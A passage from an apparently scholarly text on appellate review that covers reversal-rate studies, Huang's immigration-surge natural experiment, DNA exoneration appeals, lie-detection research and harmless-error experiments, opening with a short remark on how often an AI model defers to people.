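Partial improvements in what the person knows or what the assistant can communicate can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the file example, the assistant should always ask if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the assistant should ask only half the time, yet the average result improves from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues found similar cases in which the assistant asks less when it can send more messages, though still not enough to convey everything. How often a machine defers to people is therefore a poor measure of how well they work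 together.

Garber and colleagues assume that asking has no drawbacks, that the person and the assistant interact only once, and that they want the same thing. The last assumption matters most for safety. If the assistant might have the kind of bias that Baker and Kornhauser allow for in a trial court, the person could not safely leave a decision to it just because it knew more.

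## What court records show about reversals and missed errors

Researchers have used courts' many written decisions to measure how often appellate judges change a result, to find out what affects that rate, and to trace the appeals of people whom DNA tests later cleared.

### How often appeals succeed

Most appeals in the United States fail. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, puts the share of appellants who win anything below 10 per cent, so anyone who always guessed that the appellate court would affirm would usually be right. The share varies widely with the kind of appeal. In the two regional courts that Huang (2011) studied in *Lightened Scrutiny*, it was 10 to 13 per cent for civil appeals. Cohen and Dehejia (2025), in *Judges Judging Judges*, give 37 per cent for decisions that the federal appeals courts chose to publish after 2000. The figures for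 criminal cases that Garrett collects in *Judging Innocence* range from under 1 per cent to 68 per cent.

| Appeals counted | Share that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil appeals, Second and Ninth Circuits, 1999–2001 | About 10% and 13% | Huang |
| Published federal appeals decisions after 2000 | 37% | Cohen and Dehejia |
| Rape and murder convictions without a death sentence | 10% | Garrett |
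| Death sentences, 1973–1995 | 68% | Garrett |
| State prisoners' later petitions to federal courts, filed since 2000 | 0.35% | Garrett |

The rates differ partly because researchers count differently. Huang includes a case if the judges undid any part of the ruling, while Garrett includes only new trials that survived every further appeal. Courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse, which raises the rate for published decisions. The 68 per cent figure for death sentences combines the results of up to three rounds of review.

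None of these studies breaks its figures down by standard of review. Lawyers must state the standard for each issue in their briefs, but the federal courts' database records little about a case beyond its type and outcome. Martin Hale's appeal would count as one reversal, although his three complaints called for different standards.

Garrett's counts by type of claim come closest to filling the gap. They cover 133 people whom DNA tests later cleared:

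- Eighty of them challenged rulings on evidence under state law, which appellate judges usually review for abuse of discretion, and six won new trials.
- Thirty-four attacked the jury instructions, and two won.
- Sixty argued that no rational jury could have convicted them, and one won.

The last of these tests is very deferential, so its poor result is unsurprising. The other numbers are too small to rank the standards.

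### Why a low rate proves little

Guthrie and George (2005) point out in *The Futility of Appeal* that the U.S. Supreme Court usually reverses the decisions it reviews, while the federal appeals courts almost always affirm. This contrast is poor evidence about which lower courts make more mistakes, because the justices choose their cases and can pick rulings they doubt. The appeals courts have to act on every appeal, but the parties decide which cases reach them. Someone who won at trial because of an obvious error has good reason to settle before the appellate judges see it, and if the case settles, the error never enters the statistics.

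Suppose two court systems each hear 400 appeals. In the first, 40 of the trial judges' decisions are wrong, and the appellate judges reverse all 40. In the second, 160 are wrong, and the appellate judges reverse only 40 of them. Both systems have a reversal rate of 10 per cent, but the second leaves 120 wrong decisions standing.

Comparisons between courts have the same weakness. Huang notes that the court with the higher reversal rate may be the more deferential one, if it receives more appeals that deserve to succeed. Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Judge John Gibbons noticed that reversals had declined for decades while caseloads grew, and suspected that overworked appellate judges were deferring more. But prisoners had also begun to appeal much more often in their own lawsuits. If those appeals were weaker than average, the reversal rate would have fallen even if judges had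 not become more deferential.

Guthrie and George consider several explanations for the high rate of affirmance, including the selection of cases, judges' political attitudes and a psychological preference for leaving things as they are. The overall rate is compatible with all of them, so to tell them apart, a researcher needs an event that changes the reviewing judges' situation without changing the appeals.

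### A flood of immigration cases

Huang found such an event. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals. In March 2002 the Board extended to most of its cases a faster procedure that let a single member uphold a deportation order without giving reasons. Many more of the people who lost at the Board then took their cases to the federal appeals courts. Under the law, about three-quarters of these cases went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the Ninth Circuit in the West. Each court's caseload rose by more than 40 per cent, and Congress created no new judgeships.

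Huang studied civil appeals from the federal trial courts, such as disputes over contracts, copyright and job discrimination, rather than the immigration cases themselves. Their only connection with the surge was that the same appeals courts had to decide them. The immigration cases came straight from the agency, so they had not crowded the trial courts or lowered the quality of civil trials. Huang also left out prisoners' lawsuits because recent statutes had changed the law on them.

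Three years into the surge, the reversal rate in civil appeals had dropped by about 4 percentage points in each of the two flooded courts, from starting rates of about 10 and 13 per cent. At the earlier rates, roughly three or four of every ten successful appeals would now have failed. Rates in the other regional courts stayed fairly flat. The drop remained when Huang excluded people without lawyers, and when he excluded cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with the immigration appeals.

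By the spring of 1998, five of the Second Circuit's thirteen judgeships were empty because the Senate was not confirming replacements. Reversals fell while the seats stayed empty and recovered sharply after the Senate filled four of them later that year. Politics is an unlikely explanation. Republican presidents had appointed four of the five departing judges and President Clinton appointed all the new ones, so the share of Democratic appointees grew both when reversals fell and when they rose.

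All this happened while the official standards of review stayed largely the same. Huang calls the result a "silent split", in which two courts recite the same standard but one of them applies it more gently. The Supreme Court looks for disagreements in the wording of opinions and would have trouble finding this one. Losing parties seem to have missed it too, since the number of civil appeals in the flooded courts followed the same smooth, slight decline as elsewhere. (The Second Circuit did change one standard openly. In 2001 it was still reviewing mixed questions de novo, but by 2005 some of its civil opinions allowed either de novo or clear-error review, depending on the question.)

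The study does not cover criminal appeals. Its data also do not identify individual judges, so Huang could not tell how the extra work produced the drop. Judges may have relied more on staff, or decided more cases on the ground that nobody had objected in time. Ruggero Aldisert, an appellate judge, had warned that judges under pressure are tempted to affirm because a reversal requires a carefully researched opinion.

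The drop also doesn't prove that decisions got worse. Huang suggests that a court with less time may be right to defer more, because hurried judges who kept reversing at the old rate might overturn some correct rulings. The earlier example of 1,000 cases showed the same danger, since the appellate judges' review increased the number of wrong results. But even if deferring more was sensible, some people probably lost appeals they would have won a few years earlier or in another part of the country.

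### Adding judges

If overwork lowers the reversal rate, adding judges should raise it. Howell tested this with more than 700,000 opinions issued by 24 state appellate courts between 1970 and 2024, and a list of the laws that had enlarged those courts. Each added judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.50 percentage points in the reversal rate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.31 points to a rise of 1.31, so Howell could not distinguish the effect from zero.

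The interval is too wide to be evidence against Huang's finding. Virginia enlarged its appeals court from 11 judges to 17 in 2021. If every seat has the same effect, those six seats could produce anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 8, a range that easily includes a change as large as the one Huang found. Howell had only four clear cases of courts adding four or more judges at once: Colorado and Michigan in 1974, Virginia in 2021 and Arizona in 2022. Oregon and Minnesota also added that many, but their appeals courts were too new to compare fairly with earlier years. Legislatures also tend to add judges when caseloads are rising, so some of the new judges may only have kept the workload from getting worse.

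The data were noisy as well. Howell used a program to extract each case's result from the text of the opinion. The program could not classify about 6 per cent of the opinions, and its results differed from a manual check about 14 per cent of the time. The opinions came from CourtListener, a free public database that includes many unpublished opinions from some courts and none from others. Howell reproduced Huang's result with Huang's own data but could not do so with CourtListener's.

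Howell takes this failure as a sign that the CourtListener data are too poor to detect a real effect. That seems reasonable, but it also means the evidence for a workload effect still comes mainly from two courts and one official database.

### Reviewers and the judges they review

Appellate judges know which trial judge's work they are reviewing. Cohen and Dehejia asked whether it matters if presidents of the same party nominated the appellate and trial judges. They assembled more than 400,000 federal appeals from 1985 to 2020 and recorded the party of the president who nominated each appellate judge and the trial judge. Courts assign judges to appeals more or less at random, so panels of different political make-up should receive similar cases on average.

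In published decisions after 2000, panels of three Democratic nominees reversed Republican-nominated trial judges about 13 percentage points more often than panels of three Republican nominees did. Democratic panels also reversed Democratic-nominated trial judges more often than Republican panels did, though the difference was less than half as large, so the 13-point difference doesn't in itself show favouritism towards trial judges from a panel's own party. Measuring favouritism requires comparing how a panel treats trial judges from each party. Panels drawn entirely from one party were 3.5 points more likely to reverse a trial judge from the other party than one from their own, or about one extra reversal in every 29 appeals.

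Appellate judges may reverse the other party's nominees more often because judges from different parties have different legal philosophies. Those differences should matter most in politically charged cases, but Cohen and Dehejia found similar effects in charged cases and in the rest, which suggests that party loyalty plays some part. The pattern also appeared among judges appointed before 2000, so it does not come only from presidents choosing more partisan judges. The sex of the trial judge made no comparable difference, but panels with a majority of judges from minority groups were 10 percentage points less likely to reverse a minority trial judge.

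Some earlier studies, with far fewer cases than Cohen and Dehejia's, found no effect of shared party. Cohen and Dehejia could match only about half of the official court records to a database that names the judges. Most of the missing cases had ended on procedural grounds, such as a late filing. They also had no data on decisions that nobody appealed. A party who lost before a Republican-nominated judge may appeal more readily in a region with many Democratic nominees, although the comparisons allow for differences between regions in each year. When two panels treat similar appeals differently, at least one is probably making mistakes, but their reversal rates don't show which.

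Working relationships may matter more than party. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and Clare Leaver studied these relationships in England's higher courts in *Bias in Open Peer-Review* (2015). Judges there sometimes review a ruling by a judge they will soon work with, and the timing of that work is largely a matter of chance. These reviewers affirmed 30 percentage points more often than reviewers who would not soon work with the judge. The effect was stronger when the two judges held the same rank.

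This effect is much larger than Cohen and Dehejia's, but it comes from far fewer cases and applies only when the two judges will soon work together. Reviewers may be too kind to a judge they will soon work with or too hard on everyone else, and it is hard to tell which. The first seems more likely, since few people enjoy telling a colleague he was wrong just before spending weeks with him. American courts create similar situations when they borrow a trial judge to sit on an appeals panel, because that judge's temporary colleagues may review his rulings before or after the visit.

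### When the rule itself changes

In Huang's study, the official standards hardly changed but the results did. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz studied what happened when the Supreme Court did change the rule. He measured how often government agencies won in the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts, using about 500,000 published cases going back to 1875. Legal experts spent months labelling a sample by hand, and Stiglitz then trained language models to classify the rest.

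Stiglitz divided the history of judicial deference to agencies into three periods. Until 1937, judges gave some respect to an agency's reading of a statute but made up their own minds. From then until 1984, they sometimes treated the agency's reading as binding. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Chevron* that judges must accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if that reading is permissible, and this rule lasted until *Loper Bright* in 2024. If such rules strongly affected who wins, agencies should have started winning more often after 1937 and again after 1984. Stiglitz found no consistent sign of either increase in the Supreme Court or the appeals courts.

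However, agencies may have responded to the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency issues cautious regulations and wins 70 per cent of the lawsuits against them. The courts then become more deferential, so the agency tries bolder regulations and still wins 70 per cent, even though the public now has to obey different regulations. Judges also changed over the same years, most obviously when liberals replaced conservatives on the Supreme Court around 1937. Stiglitz adjusted for such changes where he could and calculated best and worst cases where he could not. He accepts that some of these doubts may never be resolved.

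He thinks practical pressures explain more than doctrine does. Judges don't have time to review most agency decisions afresh, so they tend to defer regardless of the rule. In the few cases they care about, the rule is usually flexible enough for them to reach the result they want. He mentions that Justice Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft opinion in *Chevron*, which one scholar read as relief at not having to work any further on a complicated issue.

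Huang's findings support the part about time, and Howell's neither support nor undermine it. The claim that doctrine hardly matters has weaker support. We would expect a steady win rate if the rule had no effect, but also if agencies took full advantage of it. *Loper Bright* should eventually provide another test with the same problem, because agencies that expect less deference may write more cautious regulations and keep winning about as often.

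### Two hundred innocent people

In all the studies so far, nobody knows which of the original decisions were wrong. Garrett avoided this problem by starting with convictions that were certainly mistaken. He studied the cases of the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA testing cleared after conviction, from 1989 to April 2007. Nearly all had been convicted of rape, murder or both, and they had asked for relief in the ordinary way before the tests. Written decisions existed for 133 of them.

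Before the DNA results, 18 of the 133 (14 per cent) won a new trial that survived further appeal. New juries convicted 12 of the 18 again, and DNA tests cleared the other six before their retrials could begin.

To find out whether 14 per cent was high or low, Garrett set aside death penalty cases, which courts reverse unusually often, and matched each of the remaining 121 people with another convicted person. He picked the matches at random from reported cases with the same crimes, state and year but no DNA test. Courts reversed the convictions of 11 of the innocent people (9 per cent) and 12 of the matched group (10 per cent). Appellate judges were thus no more likely to reverse the convictions of people who were certainly innocent than those of a group that was presumably mostly guilty.

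One pair shows how the matching worked. Ronnie Bullock was serving 60 years in Illinois for raping a nine-year-old girl. She and a twelve-year-old victim of a similar attack had both picked him out of a line-up. The appeals court rejected his complaint about the identification, and a DNA test cleared him in 1994. His match was Daniel Holland, also serving 60 years in Illinois for rape and kidnapping, who had confessed on a day when he suffered two broken ribs in police custody. One state court ordered a new trial, but a higher one reinstated the conviction. A federal judge later ruled for Holland, but an appeals court reversed that ruling. A judge refused his request for a DNA test. He apparently died in prison in 2005, and nobody knows whether he was guilty.

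That uncertainty affects the whole comparison, because some of the matched group may have been innocent too. The groups are also small, with 121 people in each, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference of six percentage points. Garrett, who calls his work a study of "known failures", leaves out innocent people who won an appeal and went free without needing a DNA test, so the 14 per cent probably understates how often appeals help the innocent in general.

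The written decisions also reveal how sure the judges were:

| Ruling or remark | People later cleared (133) | Matched group (121) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one error ruled harmless | 43 (32%) | 26% |
| A valid complaint, but the error was harmless | 21 (16%) | 11% |
| Judges called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" | 13 (10%) | 8% |

Judges referred in some way to the guilt of 67 of the 133, or half. Garrett's text and tables give slightly different counts for some of these items. About 60 persuaded a court at some point that at least one complaint was valid, but courts told roughly a third of those that the error was harmless. The innocent group received harmless-error rulings somewhat more often than the matched group, but they also raised more complaints, so this is weak evidence of a special bias against the innocent.

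Some of the judges had strong warning signs that a conviction might be wrong. Larry Holdren's conviction rested partly on an expert who had linked him to hairs from the crime. An early DNA test had contradicted the expert by the time a federal appeals court heard the case, but the court called the discrepancy "at most harmless error".

In about half of the 18 reversals, a court commented that the evidence was weak. One example is the case of Ronald Cotton. His trial judge had excluded evidence that someone else committed several similar crimes on the same night. North Carolina's highest court ordered a new trial because that evidence pointed to another man.

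But most of the false evidence could not be challenged effectively on appeal. Mistaken eyewitnesses had helped convict 79 per cent of the 200. Twenty-nine people complained that the police had steered a witness towards them, and none won on that ground. Of the 16 per cent who had falsely confessed, half challenged the confession and none succeeded. Scientific evidence had helped convict 57 per cent, yet nobody brought a federal claim that attacked it directly. Appellate judges mainly look for mistakes by the court, and a trial judge usually makes no mistake by letting an honest but mistaken witness testify. Appellate judges may therefore follow every rule and still leave an innocent person in prison.

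### The confession of Christopher Tapp

A later case shows how a harmless-error ruling can go wrong. In 1996 someone raped and murdered Angie Dodge in Idaho Falls. According to Wetmore, the police questioned Christopher Tapp at length over several sessions, gave him polygraph tests and told him details of the crime. His story changed several times before he implicated himself and two other men. DNA from the scene did not match him, but a jury convicted him in 1998.

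The Idaho Court of Appeals agreed that the police had violated Tapp's right to a lawyer when they took his statements on four days in January. It still upheld the conviction, because the judges thought the jury would have had Tapp's repeated admissions from later interviews, including details of his part in the crime. Tapp left prison in 2017 under a deal that kept his murder conviction in place. Two years later, investigators found Brian Dripps through genetic genealogy, which traces a DNA sample through the relatives of the person who left it. Dripps confessed, and a court cleared Tapp.

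The Idaho judges set aside Tapp's improper statements and counted his later admissions as separate evidence, which made those admissions look stronger than they were. A suspect who has already confessed has less reason to hold out the next time, and he can repeat any details the police have given him. Justice White had warned about a similar problem in *Fulminante*, where the jury might not have believed the second confession without the first.

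Wetmore cites Garrett's study to argue that such cases are part of a pattern, but he misreports some of its figures. He says that 26 per cent of the 200 cleared prisoners had errors ruled harmless, and that judges called the guilt of 8 per cent "overwhelming". Those figures, and two others in the same passage, are for Garrett's matched group. The correct figures for the cleared prisoners are higher, so the mistake weakens Wetmore's own case.

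Garrett also uses Ron Williamson, who spent 11 years on Oklahoma's death row, as an example of a harmless-error ruling that DNA exposed. Oklahoma's highest criminal court found the errors in his trial harmless in 1991. But Garrett also reports that a federal judge ordered a new trial in 1995, four years before the DNA result, because Williamson's lawyer had done such a poor job. The federal appeals court agreed, and described the evidence as "largely circumstantial and hardly overwhelming". Appellate review therefore partly worked in his case, though slowly.

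Wetmore wants judges who assess harm to pay more attention to how reliable the remaining evidence is, especially eyewitness identifications, confessions, informant testimony and weak forensic science, which have often led to the conviction of innocent people. He also proposes sending some cases back to the trial court for a hearing on a specific point. In Tapp's case, such a hearing could have examined how the police obtained the later admissions, which the appellate judges could not do from the transcript. This seems a better remedy than asking those judges to reread the transcript more sceptically, though it would take time in many cases where the defendant is guilty.

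### How often harmless-error rulings are right

Garrett started with innocent people and counted the rulings they received, so his figures don't show that a third of harmless-error rulings are mistaken. To find out how often harmless-error rulings keep innocent people in prison, a study would have to take a set of them and determine which of the defendants were innocent.

The two calculations can give very different answers. Garrett cites an estimate that between 3.3 and 5 per cent of people convicted of capital rape-murders in the 1980s were innocent. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 convicted people who appeal are innocent, and that courts find an error harmless for 32 per cent of the innocent and 26 per cent of the guilty, as in Garrett's two groups. Then 16 innocent and 247 guilty people receive harmless-error rulings, so 94 per cent of those rulings involve guilty people. The real proportion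 could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how many people who appeal are innocent.

A complete list of innocent defendants would not show which harmless-error rulings were wrong, because an error can affect the verdict whether or not the defendant is guilty. Under *Chapman*, the government must show that the error did not contribute to the verdict. Tapp's first jury might have convicted him on the later admissions alone. If so, the Idaho judges correctly predicted that the jury would still have convicted him, and he stayed in prison even though he was innocent. If improper evidence instead persuaded a doubtful jury to convict a guilty defendant, a court that calls the error harmless is wrong, but DNA testing will not reveal the mistake.

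Court files record one trial for each defendant, including the error, so they can't show what the same jurors would have done without it. To learn that, researchers have to present the same case to different groups of people and change only the improperly admitted evidence.

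## Experiments with witnesses, judges and mock jurors

The law of appeals relies on two psychological assumptions. Appeals courts defer to trial judges on the facts partly because trial judges see the witnesses, which matters only if watching people helps anyone tell whether they are lying. Appeals courts also uphold judgments despite errors they consider harmless, which is safe only if appellate judges can estimate how an error affected a jury. Experiments can test both assumptions because the researchers know who lied and can add or remove the error. However, the cases they use are much simpler than real trials.

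### Telling lies from truths

A model instruction for federal judges in the Eighth Circuit tells jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". Psychologists have tested for decades how much people learn from demeanor. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 statements of less than a minute, each by a different stranger. Usually half the statements were lies, and people judged 54 per cent of statements correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

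Observers correctly classified 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of false ones. An observer with those rates who heard 100 honest witnesses and 100 liars would believe 61 of the honest witnesses and 53 of the liars. This is better than chance, and by a common statistical measure the effect is larger than about 60 per cent of those that social psychologists study, but a court that relied on this ability alone would be wrong about nearly half the witnesses.

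The comparison most relevant to appeals is between watching a person and reading the same words. People were worst at detecting lies in silent video, where they barely beat chance. They did significantly better with a written transcript, and Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference between a transcript, a sound recording and a video with sound. Few experiments used transcripts (ten comparisons set them against silent video), so a small advantage from seeing the speaker could have gone unnoticed. The overview *Deception Detection Accuracy* also reports results slightly above chance in every medium, including face-to-face conversation.

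In his article *Demeanor* (1991), the law professor Olin Guy Wellborn had used earlier experiments of this kind to criticise the legal rules. He argued that ordinary people can't make effective use of a witness's manner, and that watching it may even make them less accurate. If he is right, the trial judge in *Anderson* could probably have learned little about Auddie Boone's honesty from her tone of voice, which the Supreme Court thought might have settled the dispute. Her tone could still have shown whether she was joking, a separate question that these experiments did not test.

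A witness's manner can also mislead. In studies that used silent video, observers believed 54 per cent of statements by people who had no special motive to be believed, but only 47 per cent of statements by people who did. Bond and DePaulo suggest that observers expect liars to look tormented, and that people who are afraid of being disbelieved look tormented too. If so, an innocent defendant who is afraid of being disbelieved may look like a liar on the witness stand.

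Experience doesn't seem to help either. In 19 studies, people whose jobs should have made them good at detecting lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, did no better than other people who heard the same statements. This weakens one of Justice White's other reasons for deference in *Anderson*, that trial judges become good at finding facts through practice. They may well improve at comparing documents or spotting gaps in a story, but they rarely find out for certain whether a witness lied, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

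Researchers disagree about why people do so badly at detecting lies. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011) describes one common explanation, that people have a false stereotype of how liars behave. Another is that lying leaves few visible signs. Of the 158 possible signs researchers have examined, most had no connection with lying, and most of the rest had only a weak one. The second explanation is worse for the courts, because training might correct a stereotype but can't make liars show more signs.

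ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) take a more hopeful view. They argue that people register lies unconsciously, in the brain, the body and their general impressions of the speaker. On this account people suppress the information because accusing someone of lying is socially costly, and become aware of it when being fooled would cost them more. A trial should be a good setting for such awareness, because judges and jurors are supposed to question what witnesses say and a mistake can be serious. However, Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy stays within a few points of 50 per cent even when the lies involve high stakes. An unconscious reaction would also be difficult to review. It resembles the "inarticulable intuitions" that Justice Blackmun refused to rely on in *Salve Regina*.

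### What else a trial judge learns

A trial judge has much more information than the people in these experiments, who usually knew nothing about the speaker's motives and had no other evidence. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which people already knew each other. Even a little exposure to the speaker beforehand raised accuracy from 52 to 56 per cent. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover a lie days or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else, and seldom by watching the speaker tell it.

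Trials supply that kind of information. Suppose a witness says on Monday that she left the office at five, and on Wednesday a guard's log shows that she left at seven. The judge can call her back and ask about it. Later experiments have confirmed that people detect lies better when they can compare what someone says with the context. Defenders of deference can therefore concede most of what Wellborn says about manner and still argue that the trial judge knows more than an appeals court.

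But most of this context is in the transcript. The appellate judges can read the witness's answer, the guard's log and her explanation in the order the trial judge heard them. In practice, they may read mainly the passages the lawyers cite, while the trial judge heard everything. The trial judge can also choose what to ask, but it is unclear how much this helps with spotting lies. In 11 studies, people who talked with the speaker were no better at spotting lies than people who watched the conversation, and they were more inclined to believe what they heard. However, an ordinary conversation is not much like cross-examination.

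In Baker and Kornhauser's model, the trial court observes local facts perfectly. If the local fact is a witness's manner, the experiments suggest that the trial judge reads it only slightly better than chance, so the appellate court would lose little by ignoring the judge's reading. An answer to a good question is more informative, but the court reporter writes it down, which makes it a global fact. The trial judge's remaining advantages are mostly the time spent on one case and the chance to follow up on an answer, neither of which depends much on seeing faces.

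In *State v. S.S.* (2017), New Jersey's highest court held that appellate judges should normally defer to a trial judge's findings from a recording, even though they can watch it too, provided that enough credible evidence supports those findings. The police had recorded their interview with a suspect, and the trial judge watched the recording to decide whether he had invoked his right to silence. The high court had previously let appellate judges decide such questions afresh because they could watch the same recording. It changed the rule because trial judges have experience in finding facts and because it saw disadvantages in letting appellate judges replace one plausible reading with another.

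This is close to what the US Supreme Court said about documents in *Anderson*, and the experiments lend it some indirect support. Suppose three appellate judges watch a witness on video, each is right 54 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 56 per cent of the time, so three people will have repeated the trial judge's work to gain two percentage points. The gain would probably be even smaller in practice, because the same misleading signs would fool all three. The research undermines the claim that trial judges are especially good at judging witnesses by their manner, but it doesn't suggest that anyone else would do much better.

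### Can judges set a confession aside?

An appellate judge who has found an error must then work out how it affected the jury. The judge can't ask the jurors, because a federal rule of evidence bars them from testifying about their deliberations. Edwards (2024) argues in *A Scientific Framework for Analyzing the Harmfulness of Trial Errors* that their testimony wouldn't settle the matter anyway, since people often don't notice what has influenced them.

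Prompted by the Supreme Court's decision in *Fulminante*, Kassin and Sukel had 85 psychology students read transcripts of a murder trial (*Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, 1997). The defendant confessed under heavy pressure in some versions, under light pressure in others, and not at all in the rest. When there was a confession, the judge either admitted it or ruled it inadmissible.

The students behaved in many ways like ideal jurors. They recognised that the confession given under heavy pressure was less voluntary, remembered the judge's ruling correctly and reported that the confession had influenced them less. But the confession still made them more likely to convict, even when they considered it coerced, when the judge had struck it from the record, and when they said it had not influenced them.

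The study had only 85 participants and at least five versions of the case, so each version had fewer than 20 readers on average. The participants were all students on an introductory course, and they read the testimony instead of hearing it. The result is still evidence against the view that an instruction to disregard a confession makes it harmless.

Appellate judges know about the confession too. Hirsch (2007), in *Confessions and Harmless Error*, argued that *Fulminante* rests on an unstated assumption that judges can keep a confession in perspective when jurors can't. In his view, judges find it as hard as anyone else to believe that an innocent person would confess, so they will see the remaining evidence as stronger than it is. He therefore wanted courts to return to automatic reversal whenever a trial court wrongly admits a confession.

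Hirsch's evidence was mostly indirect. For example, Richard Leo and Richard Ofshe had collected 60 false or probably false confessions from cases where no credible evidence linked the suspect to the crime, and judges had excluded few of them. But those judges were deciding whether to admit a confession, which depends largely on how the police obtained it. They were not judging how the case would have looked without it. In *Confession Evidence*, a review of the research, Kassin was as pessimistic as Hirsch and wrote that appellate courts can't be expected to make this judgment reasonably.

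Kassin and Brian Wallace then tested the question on judges in *Harmless Error Analysis: How Do Judges Respond to Confession Errors?* (2012). They asked 132 judges to each read one of six versions of a murder case. The defendant had either not confessed, confessed under light pressure or confessed under heavy pressure, and the other evidence was either weak or strong. Each judge decided whether the defendant was guilty and whether the confession was voluntary, and answered questions about harmless error.

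When the other evidence was weak, 17 per cent of the judges who read about no confession voted to convict, compared with 69 per cent of those who read about a confession made under heavy pressure, even though judges generally recognised that it was coerced and that the court should not have admitted it. In this, the judges resembled Kassin and Sukel's students. But when Wallace and Kassin told them to set the confession aside and consider the remaining evidence, they largely could.

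This result suggests that Hirsch was right about judges' first impressions but too pessimistic about their ability to correct them. Judges may therefore be less influenced by a confession if they ask what evidence would be left without it than if they ask whether the defendant is guilty.

The experiment has several limits. If the six groups were equal in size, each had only 22 judges. The judges worked alone from a summary, while real appeals go to panels of three with a full record and lawyers on both sides. The summary also kept the confession neatly separate from the other evidence, although the two were not neatly separate in *Fulminante* or in Christopher Tapp's case.

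Judges were less able to ignore some other kinds of information. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave judges short written cases. The judges' decisions were influenced by facts they should have ignored, including an offer made in settlement talks, a private conversation between a client and a lawyer, and the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped. This happened even when the judges themselves had ruled the information inadmissible.

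But the judges managed to ignore a confession that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. They also judged whether the police had good enough grounds for a search without being swayed by what the search had found. Judges may have more practice with these constitutional rules, or take them more seriously. Both studies found that judges can sometimes disregard a confession, but neither justifies assuming that they can disregard everything else.

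### Replaying a trial with new jurors

Wallace and Kassin tested whether judges could evaluate the untainted evidence. Under *Kotteakos* and *Chapman*, however, judges are supposed to estimate how the error affected the people who decided the case. This is harder. Hirsch cites a 1983 article by Lee Teitelbaum and colleagues that concluded judges can't do it reliably.

Judges seldom explain how they decide whether an error was harmless. Edwards reports a study in which the law professor Jason Solomon examined 263 published opinions from federal appeals courts. Fewer than 20 per cent of the harmless-error analyses used any test for harm. Judges who asked about the error's effect on the result found it harmless 93 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for judges who asked about its effect on the trial. The size of the gap suggests that the choice of test is important, but it doesn't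 prove that the choice decided the cases, because judges may ask about the trial when an error already looks serious.

Winkelman, Yokum and colleagues, in *An Empirical Method for Harmless Error*, proposed measuring an error's effect on the verdict instead of guessing it. They took three real cases and wrote two short versions of each, one with the error and one without. They assigned the versions at random to 489 people, who acted as jurors without knowing the purpose of the study or how the original trial had ended. If more people convict in the version with the error, the difference in conviction rates is an estimate of the harm the error did.

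In Martin Hale's case, one group of mock jurors would read about the robbery with the judge's faulty instruction, and another would read the same account with an instruction that the prosecution had to prove force or intimidation, along with the other elements. If 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second voted to convict, the omission would have raised the share of jurors in favour of conviction by 20 percentage points.

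Winkelman and colleagues found that their results corresponded closely with the real judges' decisions. They regard this as possible support for the method, and as a sign that it would not drastically change how often defendants get new trials. But the comparison covered only three cases, and even a perfect match on three yes-or-no questions would happen by chance one time in eight. Winkelman and colleagues also suspected judges of bias, which is why they proposed the method, so agreement with the judges can't show that the method avoids that bias.

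The results are also imprecise. If the 489 people were spread evenly over six versions, each version had about 80 readers. When close to half the readers convict, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. An experiment of that size would often miss an error that changed the minds of one juror in ten. A court that treated "no significant difference" as proof that an error was harmless would uphold convictions merely because the experiment was too small.

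Someone also has to write the version without the error, which can be the hardest part. In Tapp's case, an experimenter who removed the statements from the four January interviews but left in the later admissions would probably have found little harm. Removing everything after the first improper interview might have given the opposite result. The experiment can't show which version is correct, because that depends on how the police obtained the later admissions. Winkelman and colleagues also recognise that courts would have to set up procedures for receiving experiments like theirs.

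### How much harm, and who must prove it

Edwards's framework deals with what a court should do once it has a measurement. He separates three decisions that judges often treat as one: which kind of harm counts, how much of it is tolerable, and who has to prove it.

Edwards distinguishes harm to the defendant, meaning a higher chance of conviction or of a death sentence, from harm to the trial, meaning a distortion in how the jury understood the case. An error can distort the trial but help the defendant. For example, if the judge wrongly admits a coerced confession, the jurors might be so disgusted by how the police behaved that they begin to doubt the whole investigation. Edwards doesn't choose between the two kinds of harm, but he complains that Justin Murray, who wants judges to weigh all the interests a rule protects, never explains how to measure those interests or add them up.

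To work out how much an error must raise the chance of conviction, Edwards starts from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), in which the Supreme Court set the test for prisoners who say their lawyers were incompetent. The prisoner must show a "reasonable probability" of a different result. Some conceivable effect isn't enough, but the prisoner need not show that a different result was more likely than not. Edwards therefore puts the minimum increase above zero but below 50 percentage points. Courts have not specified it further.

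The burden of proof then determines who wins when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts would tolerate an error that raised the chance of conviction by up to 10 percentage points, and that an experiment puts the increase at 12 points, with a margin of error from 4 to 20. On an ordinary appeal, the prosecution must show that the error was harmless. The defendant wins because the true figure may well be above 10. If he instead raises the same error years later in a federal habeas case, he must show that it was harmful, and he stays in prison because the true figure may be below 10.

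Judges already reach different results in the two kinds of case, as they did in *Brecht*. With numbers, they could see why, and two judges could find out whether they disagree about the size of the effect or about how much harm to tolerate. But somebody would have to choose the figure of 10. Judges may prefer "reasonable probability" to a number because few would want to write that a 9 per cent higher risk of wrongful imprisonment is acceptable.

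### From twelve opinions to one verdict

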